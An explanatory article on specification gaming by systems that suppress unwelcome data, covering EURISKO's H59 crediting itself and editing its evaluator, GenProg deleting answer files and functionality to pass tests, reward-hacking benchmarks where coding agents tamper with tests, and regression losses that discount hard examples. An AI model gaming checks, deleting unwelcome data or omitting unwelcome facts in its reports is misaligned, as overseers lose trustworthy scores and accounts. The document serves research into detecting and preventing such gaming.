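# Specification gaming by learning systems that suppress unwelcome data

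## How a score computed from data can reward losing the data

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term roughly this way in *Specification gaming* and had by then gathered around 60 examples from artificial intelligence research. Some systems game their objectives by losing data. If a system can influence which data are used to compute its score, it can improve the score by deleting, discounting or avoiding data that would worsen it. Those are often the data its designers most wanted it to learn from.

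### The intended objective and the coded one

A learning system is a program that changes its own behaviour to improve a score computed from data. Neural networks are the familiar kind, but older search and evolutionary programs, which generate many candidates and keep those that score best, are learning systems too. The score may be a loss to be minimised, usually a measure of prediction error, or a reward to be maximised. Rewards go to agents, which are systems that choose actions according to a rule called a policy and observe the results. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a person, a suite of software tests or another model.

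Designers start with an intended objective, which is what they want done, whether or not they write it down. They give the program a coded objective, the quantity it actually raises or lowers. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug in its new place within a certain time and nothing broken. Their code might encourage the robot to keep some distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The coded objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective.

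Many proxies depend on a particular body of data. In image classification, another of Rudner and Toner's examples, the designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but the coded objective counts mistakes on one given set of labelled images. Changing that set can therefore change the score even if the model stays the same.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a proxy going wrong. An agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although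 it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), retelling the episode in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that the scoring rule alone does not explain it. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so mistakes in the coded objective can matter more as algorithms improve. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule of thumb that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Separate theorems address when a proxy can be gamed.

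Specification gaming remains common. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records whether AI agents take them. Its judges found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their verdicts on submitted solutions, and prompts that drew attention to validity did not reliably lower the rate. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure does not show how often agents game ordinary work. Taking a planted shortcut is also different from losing data.

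The boat lost no data either, and every target it hit counted. Losing data becomes an option when another assumption fails, namely that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. Krakovna and colleagues describe this assumption as common. A system that influences its own scoring data breaks a closely related assumption, and this is easy to miss because the formula stays the same and only its inputs change.

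### A predictor that may drop its worst cases

Suppose a predictor makes 100 predictions, 80 with an error of 1 and 20 with an error of 10. The mean error is (80 × 1 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 2.8. If the predictor can choose which cases count and drops the 20 bad ones, the mean falls to 80 / 80 = 1.0. No prediction has improved, and the mean over all 100 cases is still 2.8.

A predictor can bring its mean error down to 1.0 in one step by dropping the 20 hard cases. Halving its error on each of them would only bring the mean down to 1.8. To reach 1.0 without dropping anything, it would have to cut all 20 errors from 10 to 1, which might take far more data or a better model, and might be impossible.

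| What the predictor does | Cases counted | Reported mean error | Mean error over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Halves its error on the 20 hard cases | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Drops the 20 hard cases | 80 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Drops every case, where the code scores an empty set as zero | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

For any set of *n* cases with mean error *m*, removing a case with error *e* changes the mean by (*m* − *e*) / (*n* − 1), so the mean falls whenever the removed case is worse than average. Because each such removal lowers the average, a case that used to be middling can become worse than average, and removing it would then lower the mean further. If all the errors differ, the mean is lowest when only the case with the smallest error remains.

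Designers can penalize a predictor for dropping cases. Suppose the code adds a fixed penalty for each missing case and always divides the total by 100. With a penalty of 4, the predictor still gains by dropping the hard cases, since its score comes to (80 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 1.6. With a penalty of 10, it gains nothing by dropping them. With any penalty below 1, it gets its best score by dropping all 100 cases. The right penalty therefore depends on how large the errors would have been, which is hard to know for cases that nobody has scored.

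The last row of the table depends on a programming decision. Once the hard cases are gone, dropping easy ones leaves the mean at 1.0 unless all of them are dropped. The mean of no numbers is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so a programmer has to decide what the code does in that case. The mean function in Python's *statistics* module raises an error, while other code returns zero. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.layers.wrappers*, part of a library for detecting objects in images, wraps a standard loss function so that it "returns 0 (instead of nan) for empty inputs", where "nan" marks an undefined number. Debian's *roi_heads.py*, which contains code for outlining objects in images, also returns zero when there are no outlines to score.

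Both files sensibly return zero for a batch with nothing to score, so that it does not wreck a training run. They compute the zero by multiplying the network's output by zero, so an empty batch produces no gradient. The zero becomes dangerous in a program that compares whole scores and keeps the candidate with the lowest. If a candidate can leave itself with nothing to score, its error of zero beats any candidate that has data and makes some error. Using the total error instead of the mean has the same result without any special handling of empty batches, because the sum of no errors is zero.

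### Where the data can go missing

A system can lose data at several points between the world and the score: among the training examples, in its observations, in the feedback on its goals, in the test results and in the final report. Suppression here means anything a system does at any of these points that keeps unwelcome data from counting.

The predictor above loses training examples, and it doesn't need a delete command to do so. A system that sets the weight of each example in its own loss can reduce the weights of the hard examples to almost zero while every example stays on file.

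A system can lose data by never collecting it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. They note that capping the reward would not prevent the robot from closing its eyes. A blind robot in a filthy office gets the same reward as a sighted robot in a clean one, so the reward is not unusually high and the cap has no effect.

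In another version of the thought experiment, the robot hides whenever people are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. Its camera may work perfectly, but the robot loses feedback on the goal, so its list of things to clean up stays short.

Test results are at risk when the system can edit the test files, as coding agents can in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking. Held-out data, which designers use only to check the system and keep out of its reach, give some protection because the system cannot delete them.

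A final report can leave something out even when every earlier stage was sound. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model receives a batch of tasks in separate text files, one of which is empty. The prompt warns the model that a program will loosely check that every task has an answer in the correct basic format. The model counts as gaming if its answer to the empty task passes the check and gives no sign that the description was missing. It has then left out the sentence a reader of the answers would most need, one saying that there was no task description.

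### Suppression and its look-alikes

Data are unwelcome to such a program only in the sense that counting them would worsen its score. Saying that the program ignores data that disappoint it is harmless as long as nobody takes this as a claim about psychology. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about agents in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Many high-scoring agents stayed near the top and killed monsters for points. The agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable" and were maximising the feedback they got.

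Data also go missing for reasons unrelated to a score. A useful test is whether the same data would have gone missing if counting them had improved the score.

Faulty measurements can justify deleting data. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, works through eight mass-spectrometer readings of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and one is 245.57. The high reading is 2.47 standard deviations from the mean, above the test's critical value of 2.03, so it counts as an outlier. Dropping it would move the mean from 206.4 to 200.8. NIST advises analysts to find out first whether the reading is an error, then correct it if they can and delete it if they cannot. If they have no reason to doubt the reading, they should not delete it without careful thought. The 20 bad cases in the worked example could likewise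 be deleted if a broken sensor had produced them and the errors could not be corrected. Their large errors alone would only be a reason to inspect the sensor.

Filters that people choose are a separate case, and the standard anecdote about one is partly wrong. NASA's software kept the low satellite readings that showed the Antarctic ozone hole, although the story says it threw them out. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who called the story a myth. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as possible errors, because nobody had reliably reported a value that low before 1983. In July 1984 the staff noticed a sudden rise in flags in the data for the previous October. They compared the flagged readings with those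 from the ground station at the South Pole, which was mistakenly reporting 300 units. That error made them cautious, and a British team published first, in May 1985.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, trace the flags to the method of calculation. It relied on 21 standard ozone profiles running from 200 to 650 units and could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it rejected a large amount of Antarctic data. The filter did keep true readings out of the first results, but scientists had set its limits beforehand based on what they then knew about ozone, the software was not rewarded for rejecting data, and the large number of flags alerted the staff.

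An ordinary bug can look even more like suppression, because the lost data may be bad news. In October 2020 the British government told Parliament, in its *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, that England's reported daily COVID-19 cases had left out 15,841 positive results over eight days because an automated transfer of files from the laboratories had failed. The published figures looked better than the truth, but no part of the transfer software had adjusted itself to produce that result.

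A learning system can game its specification by exploiting a bug it comes upon, if doing so raises its score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead exploited a flaw in the simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A file transfer that loses records by accident has a bug, but a program that learned to trigger the same failure because missing records raised its score would be suppressing data.

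## Early search programs that deleted what counted against them: EURISKO and GenProg

A system can suppress only the data it can reach. EURISKO, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, could change the records it used to rate its own rules. GenProg, a program-repair tool from 2009, ran its trial programs where they could delete the answers to its tests.

### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

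*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts in fields such as set theory, chip design and a naval wargame, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding more concepts. EURISKO stored every concept and rule as a record with named slots. One slot, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000, which the program raised or lowered with experience. An energy gun in the wargame started with a Worth of 500 and ended with 100, because ships carrying it kept losing simulated battles. Rules had Worths as well, and other things being equal, the program preferred to run rules with higher Worths.

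Other slots recorded where things came from. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every creator slot at first held Lenat's name, but more and more came to hold the name of a rule. A rule could therefore earn credit for what it had helped to find.

One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team could not see what made it so good, so they monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 entered its own name as one of the discoverers. The rating was a proxy for usefulness, and H59 could raise it without finding anything. Lenat had trouble preventing such tricks because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

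H59 gamed its score by adding false entries rather than suppressing data. Lenat's paper confirms that EURISKO also produced a rule to eliminate all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The rule was itself machine-made, and EURISKO chose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem. Lenat does not report that the deletions would have raised any score, so the episode looks more like a bad rule than specification gaming.

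EURISKO sometimes had good grounds for deleting a rule. It once loosened a well-tried heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the quick check of whether the heuristic might apply. The new version passed the check much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the old one and saved no noticeable time, so EURISKO deleted it. By contrast, the rule against machine-made heuristics would have deleted good and bad ones alike.

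The accounts of both bugs are anecdotes from the program's author, and they do not show how often such rules arose. Lenat also intervened in the selection during the wargame runs. He reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked.

EURISKO found loopholes of a different kind in the wargame's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first such hit did no harm. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat wanted to win, so exploiting the rules served the intended objective as well as the coded one.

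### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg takes a faulty C program and a suite of tests. Some tests already pass and show what the program must keep doing, while at least one fails and exposes the bug. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by the tool's creators, describes its method as genetic programming, a random search modelled on biological evolution.

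GenProg makes many variants of the program by deleting, copying or reordering its existing code, and by combining changes from different variants. It then compiles each variant and counts how many tests that variant passes. Variants that pass more tests get more offspring in the next round. The search succeeds when a variant passes every test, and that variant's changes become the patch.

The coded objective is the number of tests passed. The intended objective is a program without the bug that still does everything else its users need, and no test suite covers all of that.

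### An empty list and a missing answer file

Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, described some of the tool's stranger repairs in a 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retold several of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes whose co-authors include Weimer and others who worked on GenProg.

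MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The researchers' tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patched program returned an empty list for every input, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

The test did not check that the output contained the numbers from the input. A list cut down to a single number would therefore also have passed, although both accounts mention only the empty list. Either list would have failed if the test had also required each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. Returning an empty list is similar to a predictor dropping all its cases and getting an error of zero.

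The answer files disappeared in a project that applied the same method to assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler turns a program. The researchers stored the ideal output in text files and gave higher scores to variants whose output was closer to it. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found them still plainly broken. One variant had deleted all the answer files when it ran, and the test function then gave full marks to that variant and all its peers.

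In Weimer's shorter version, the repair deleted the trusted output file and printed nothing. The test function probably treated a missing trusted file as no difference, whatever a variant printed, because the other variants passed too. A match between empty output and a missing file might explain only why the variant that deleted the file passed.

A variant could arrive at the deletion without intermediate steps, since random changes to code can produce almost any behaviour and the score determines which behaviours survive. If the test function had counted a missing file as a failure, deleting it would have gained the variant nothing. The deletion did more damage than the empty list, which affected only the score of the program that returned it. With the answers gone, every variant scored the same, so the search could no longer separate good variants from bad ones. Language-model coding agents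 have since tampered with tests too, though they can read the test files first.

Weimer gives other examples. A small web server had a bug that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which send data to the server. GenProg had five tests for the server, all for ordinary functions such as fetching a page, and it removed the POST function. In another project, the researchers limited processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost no processor time.

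Weimer suggests that anyone writing tests for a repair tool check whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them. The sorting test would have failed this check. Better tests helped in some of these cases, such as the web server, where a sixth test led to a high-quality repair. Lehman and colleagues report that in all their GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly improved programs.

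### What the published patches did

Larger programs gave a less encouraging result. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in well-known open-source programs for about $8 each. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the 414 patches behind this claim and the test suites. They applied each patch, rebuilt the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output.

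Only 110 patches gave the right output on every test input. Qi and colleagues call such patches plausible. The other 304 failed on at least one input from the test suite they had supposedly passed.

The software that ran the tests was at fault. For libtiff, a library for handling images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and did not check the image. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 passed even though their output was wrong.

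The script that ran the tests for the programming language php was itself a php program, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of php that it was supposed to be testing. A bad patch could therefore change how its own tests were marked. If the patched php crashed, the testing software discarded the part of the exit status that would have shown the crash, and recorded a pass. Only 29 php patches actually passed all their tests. Lenat had met the same weakness in EURISKO, where the code being evaluated could alter its evaluator.

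Qi and colleagues then checked whether each plausible patch removed the defect. They found 5 correct patches among the 414, covering 2 of the 105 defects. For every plausible patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that it failed. They also found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion. This count includes patches that insert one "return" or "exit" statement, which makes the program skip the code after it.

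Deletion often passed the tests because only one test exercised the faulty feature. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. In one test, the check reported an overflow when there was none, but no test included a real overflow. GenProg's patches removed the check, which made the failing test pass but reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run code.

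Most of these patches deleted program functions and left the test data alone, so they are a weaker case of suppression than the missing answer file. They still removed the one unwelcome result in the suite by deleting the code that produced it, and they damaged functionality that the tests did not cover.

An earlier study had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of the patches just remove functionality. The study measured maintainability, and an incorrect patch can be very easy to maintain.

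### A tool that could only delete

Qi and colleagues built Kali to see what deletion alone could achieve. It can force a condition to be always true or always false, insert a "return" statement, or remove a statement or block. It tries these changes on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the defect and accepts a patch if the patched program gives the right output on all the test inputs. Kali never had more than 1,700 patches to try for a defect, while the older tools seem to have had tens of thousands.

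They compared it with GenProg and two related tools. RSRepair uses random search instead of evolution, and AE tries to avoid testing equivalent patches more than once.

| Tool | Defects considered | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues think Kali's patches can help a developer locate bugs, but they do not recommend using it to fix them. Kali is mainly useful here as a control. It could not write new logic, yet it did at least as well on these tests as tools that could, so passing the tests was poor evidence that GenProg had repaired anything.

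Other researchers soon used Kali in this way. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, a 2015 study of the Defects4J dataset, rebuilt GenProg and Kali for Java and used Kali to find bugs with weak tests. If removing code makes a failing test pass, the tests often check too little of what that code was meant to do. The study analysed 42 plausible patches by hand and found 8 that were undoubtedly correct. Qi and colleagues cite its results as broadly consistent with their own.

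Qi and colleagues checked whether GenProg only needed better tests. They repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced incorrect patches. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, GenProg produced no patches.

The better tests stopped the gaming but did not lead to any repairs. One likely reason is that GenProg could seldom build a correct patch from the code available to it. A later tool, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could generate only 3 of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about the defects for which GenProg had found only wrong patches.

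The score may also have given the search too little guidance. Most of the defects had just one failing test, so the unrepaired program already scored one point below the maximum. A variant halfway to a real repair scored no better than one that had made no progress.

These results may not hold for other programs, and Qi and colleagues expect deletion to work less well where tests cover the faulty feature more thoroughly. GenProg's own developers assembled the set of 105 defects, so it was not chosen to make GenProg look bad. Qi and colleagues count 36 of the 105 as deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs.

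### The developers' answer and the use of held-out tests

GenProg's developers did not dispute that the testing software had errors. Qi and colleagues understood that the developers already knew of the problems and were working on them, and thanked Weimer for comments on a draft. In its list of GenProg publications, squaresLab, a research group connected with the tool, now asks researchers to use a newer dataset, ManyBugs, instead of the 2012 one.

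In the 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues respond to the wider criticism. They accept that tests are only a partial specification, and that some program can always pass them without doing what people want. But they think comparing each patch with the developer's fix is probably too strict, because a bug can have many good repairs. For example, GenProg stopped an attack on openldap, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop. Unlike the official fix, this limited certain request tags to values up to 127, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behaved identically in practice.

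Le Goues and colleagues also defend some deletions. In one experiment, they replayed recorded traffic to a web server after GenProg had closed a security hole in php. Some repairs disabled single-character replacement in text, but the share of php requests with a changed result was not statistically different from zero. They argue that losing a little-used function may be acceptable when the security hole is serious and no human is available to fix it.

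If an operator wants the hole closed almost regardless of what else is lost, a patch that sacrifices a feature meets the intended objective. This defense is weaker for the 2012 patches, because Qi and colleagues had an input on which each bad patch gave a wrong result, not just a difference from the official fix.

Researchers now commonly check patches against tests that the repair tool did not use. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Le Goues, 2015) used an independent test suite to measure how far patches overfit, meaning that they pass the tests used to make them but fail others. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

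*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes two established ways of judging patches. Researchers who build a repair tool either inspect its patches and those of competing tools by hand, or run an independent test suite generated by another program. One such program, DiffTGen, looks for inputs that expose a bad patch, and has caught incorrect patches from both GenProg and Kali.

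Held-out tests still cover only part of what the program should do, so a patch that removes a feature neither suite tests will pass both.

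## Regression networks that write off hard examples as noise

A regression network predicts a quantity such as a distance or a price. Some of these networks also predict how noisy each example is, and the usual way of training them gives less weight to examples with more predicted noise. Such a network can lower its loss on a hard example by predicting more noise, without improving its prediction. This can suppress data without deleting any files, whereas GenProg's broken variants got full marks after one of them deleted the answer files.

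### The loss and its gradients

In 1994 David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed neural networks that output both a mean, *μ*, which serves as the prediction, and a variance, *σ*², which estimates the expected squared error. The method suits heteroscedastic data, in which the amount of noise varies with the input. A network that estimates distances from a photograph, for example, might give a small variance for a textured floor and a large one for a blank wall.

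The usual loss for these networks is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one example it is

*L* = ½ log *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

where *y* is the true value in the training data, log is the natural logarithm, and a constant is left out. Training lowers the average of *L* over all the examples.

The second term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so a larger variance reduces the penalty for any error. The first term grows with the variance, which stops the network from lowering its loss by predicting very large variances everywhere.

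Training works by gradient descent, which changes the network in small steps that lower the loss. The direction and size of each step depend on two gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes with each output:

∂*L*/∂*μ* = (*μ* − *y*) / *σ*²

∂*L*/∂*σ*² = (*σ*² − (*y* − *μ*)²) / (2*σ*⁴)

The size of the first gradient, which determines how strongly an example affects the prediction, is the error divided by the variance. If the loss were half the squared error, the size would be the error alone. The second gradient is negative when the variance is smaller than the squared error and positive when it is larger, so training moves the variance towards the squared error.

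Suppose the network makes an error of 1 on an example and predicts a variance of 0.01. It can lower its loss by raising the variance to 1, or by learning the example well enough to reduce the error to 0.1.

| State of the example | Error | Variance | Loss | Pull on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.01 | 47.7 | 100 |
| After raising the variance | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After learning the example | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1.8 | 10 |

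Learning the example gives the lowest loss, but raising the variance achieves about 95 percent of the same reduction without improving the prediction. It also cuts the example's pull from 100 to 1, so training then does much less to make the network learn it.

When one network has both kinds of example in the table, a point with an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 pulls on the mean ten times as hard as a point with an error of 1 and a variance of 1. Under squared error, the point with the larger error would pull ten times as hard. Whenever the variance matches the squared error, the pull is 1 divided by the error, so the worst predictions get the weakest correction.

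The logarithm acts like the penalty for missing cases in the earlier example, where a predictor drops its worst cases. The penalty is mild, because multiplying the variance by 100 adds only 2.3 to the loss, however large the discounted error is.

### A sine wave that the network did not learn

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that this failure can be severe even on an easy problem. They trained networks on points from the curve *y* = 0.4 sin(2π*x*), with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve as well as the noise allowed within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted it poorly after ten million.

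They then tried other optimizers and settings, running each for two million updates. None brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1, though the best possible value was 0.01. Larger networks and larger steps tended to help, but most combinations still failed.

Early in training, the network fits roughly the best straight line and raises its predicted variance to match the errors. This state is fairly stable because points above and below the line pull the fit in opposite directions. Random differences between the small batches of data eventually break the balance, and the network begins to fit the curve in one region.

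Where the network already fits well, the variance shrinks along with the errors, so the points there gain weight. If the error falls to the noise level of 0.01, a matching variance gives each point a weight of 10,000, while a point elsewhere with an error of 0.3 has a weight of about 11. The network keeps refining the part it already fits and makes little progress on the rest, so the variance there stays high.

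Seitzer and colleagues describe the effect as a change in the training data. On average, dividing each example's gradient by its variance affects the mean in the same way as using squared error and sampling that example less often. By this measure, the chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

A similar imbalance appeared in simulated data from a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Seitzer and colleagues compared the sampling chances under the Gaussian loss with those implied by the errors of a network trained on squared error. This comparison allows for some examples being harder than others, but the Gaussian loss still undersampled drastically, and some points had almost no chance of being drawn.

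In a simpler simulation called ObjectSlide, the network predicts how an object will move along a line, given its current state and an agent's action. Trained with the Gaussian loss, the network predicted the easy examples very accurately but made large errors on a long tail of hard ones, for which it also predicted high variances. Seitzer and colleagues found that these hard examples were "the most important data points", because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. A planner that relied on this network would get better predictions when little was happening than during those interactions.

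### Restoring some of the weight

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a small change called β-NLL. It multiplies each example's loss by its variance raised to a power *β*, usually between 0 and 1:

*L*_β = [(*σ*²)^*β*] × (½ log *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²))

The square brackets mark a stop-gradient, which treats the enclosed value as a constant when computing gradients. This prevents the network from learning to reduce its loss by changing the multiplier. The multiplier therefore only scales each example's step, and the gradient for the mean becomes (*μ* − *y*) / (*σ*²)^(1−*β*).

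The two points compared above show what different values of *β* do.

| *β* | Pull of the point with error 0.1, variance 0.01 | Pull of the point with error 1, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary Gaussian loss) | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (the same pull as squared error) | 0.1 | 1 |

With *β* set to 0.5, networks fitted the sine wave without difficulty across a range of sizes and learning rates. On ObjectSlide, this setting reduced the root-mean-square error on test data from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly better than the 0.0068 from squared error. On the robot-arm data, the error fell from 0.00163 to 0.00096. The likelihood of the test data, which also depends on how good the predicted variances are, improved on both tasks.

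The results elsewhere were more mixed. Across 12 standard regression datasets, squared error was always best or statistically tied for best at predicting the mean. β-NLL with *β* at 0.5 was best or tied on seven, and the ordinary Gaussian loss on five. On a yacht dataset, β-NLL had a larger average error than the Gaussian loss. For estimating depth in photographs, β-NLL gave slightly better predictions but a worse likelihood. Methods based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance, generally gave better likelihoods but less accurate means.

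The value of the β-weighted loss is a poor measure of a model's quality because the multiplier changes with the variances. Seitzer and colleagues therefore advise monitoring training with the ordinary Gaussian loss and the root-mean-square error. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series, uses their method with a *β* of 0.5.

### When ignoring an example is right

Discounting high-variance examples can also help. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, called it "learned loss attenuation" and argued that it makes a network more robust to noisy data and wrong labels. They noted that the logarithm term in the loss discourages excessive discounting: "The model can learn to ignore the data – but is penalised for that."

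This weighting has a sound statistical basis. If two thermometers measure the same temperature, one with an error variance of 0.01 and the other with a variance of 1, a plain average of their readings has a variance of about 0.25. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to about 0.0099, slightly below that of the more precise thermometer alone. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting, gives the general result that if the predicted variances converge to the true ones, the Gaussian loss approaches the best linear unbiased estimator, which is the most precise unbiased weighted average of the data.

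The thermometer example assumes the variances are known, but a network has to learn them from its own errors. An error of 1 produces the same gradients whether the label is faulty or the label is correct and the network has not yet learned the example. NIST advises finding out whether an outlier is a mistake before deleting it, but the formula includes no such check.

Kendall and Gal tested the approach on images. For depth, they used a version of the loss based on absolute instead of squared errors. They report that reducing the influence of noisy data improved performance by 1 to 3 percent. On Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths, predicting the variance lowered the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. The root-mean-square error, which is more sensitive to large mistakes, barely changed, going from 3.92 to 3.93.

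They also trained on a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D images, using a network that estimated uncertainty about its weights as well as the noise. The root-mean-square error fell from 5.76 to 3.87 as the training data increased, but the average predicted noise variance stayed at around 0.5. This supports their reading, since that variance should have fallen along with the errors if it mainly reflected unfinished learning.

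An example may stay hard however much data the network sees. Kendall and Gal found high variances for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, and they credit the gains to reducing the influence of both "systematic noise and difficult concepts". Ignoring noise helps the network learn, but its designers may have wanted it to learn the difficult concepts. Seitzer and colleagues accept that giving high-variance examples less weight is desirable when the variance reflects randomness in the data. They think the modeller has to decide how much those examples matter.

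### Whether this is gaming

*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) describes the Gaussian loss as a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is lowest only when the predicted mean and variance are both correct. In the sine-wave case, the network therefore had a high loss as well as a bad fit. The correct curve with the correct variance has an average loss of about −4.1, while a flat line through the same data with a matching constant variance has a loss of about −0.8.

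The sine-wave network improved its score by discounting data, but then got stuck far short of the best score available. The boat in CoastRunners and GenProg's empty list, by contrast, both scored very well. The network's fault lay in how training proceeded, and calling the result specification gaming would stretch the term.

The answer changes if the network cannot fit everything. The earlier predictor has 80 errors of 1 and 20 errors of 10. If each variance matches the squared error, each example's loss is the logarithm of the error plus one half. Halving the 80 small errors then lowers the total loss by about 55, while cutting the 20 large errors from 10 to 1 lowers it by only 46. A network with the capacity for just one of these improvements therefore achieves a lower loss by improving its easy predictions. Under squared error, the second improvement would reduce the loss 33 times as much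 as the first.

A network large enough to memorise a finite training set has a different problem. If it predicts an example exactly, the squared-error term in that example's loss is zero, and the loss falls without limit as the predicted variance approaches zero. The result about proper scoring rules doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average over all the data the world could produce.

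Designers usually prevent memorisation with regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler functions, but this can bring back the neglect of hard examples in an extreme form. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reports that "just the tiniest amount of regularization on the mean network" can make a constant prediction the preferred solution. The variance output then accounts for all the remaining errors, and the network treats the whole pattern in the data as noise, this time because the penalised objective favours that solution.

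Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, analysed the problem with tools from statistical physics. They proved that, in an idealised model of a very flexible network, the unregularised loss has no finite minimum. Penalising only the mean or only the variance also leaves the loss unbounded, so designers need to regularise both. They found that the predicted mean and variance both behaved well in a fairly narrow range of settings between memorising the data and explaining it all as noise, with sharp transitions at some of the range's edges.

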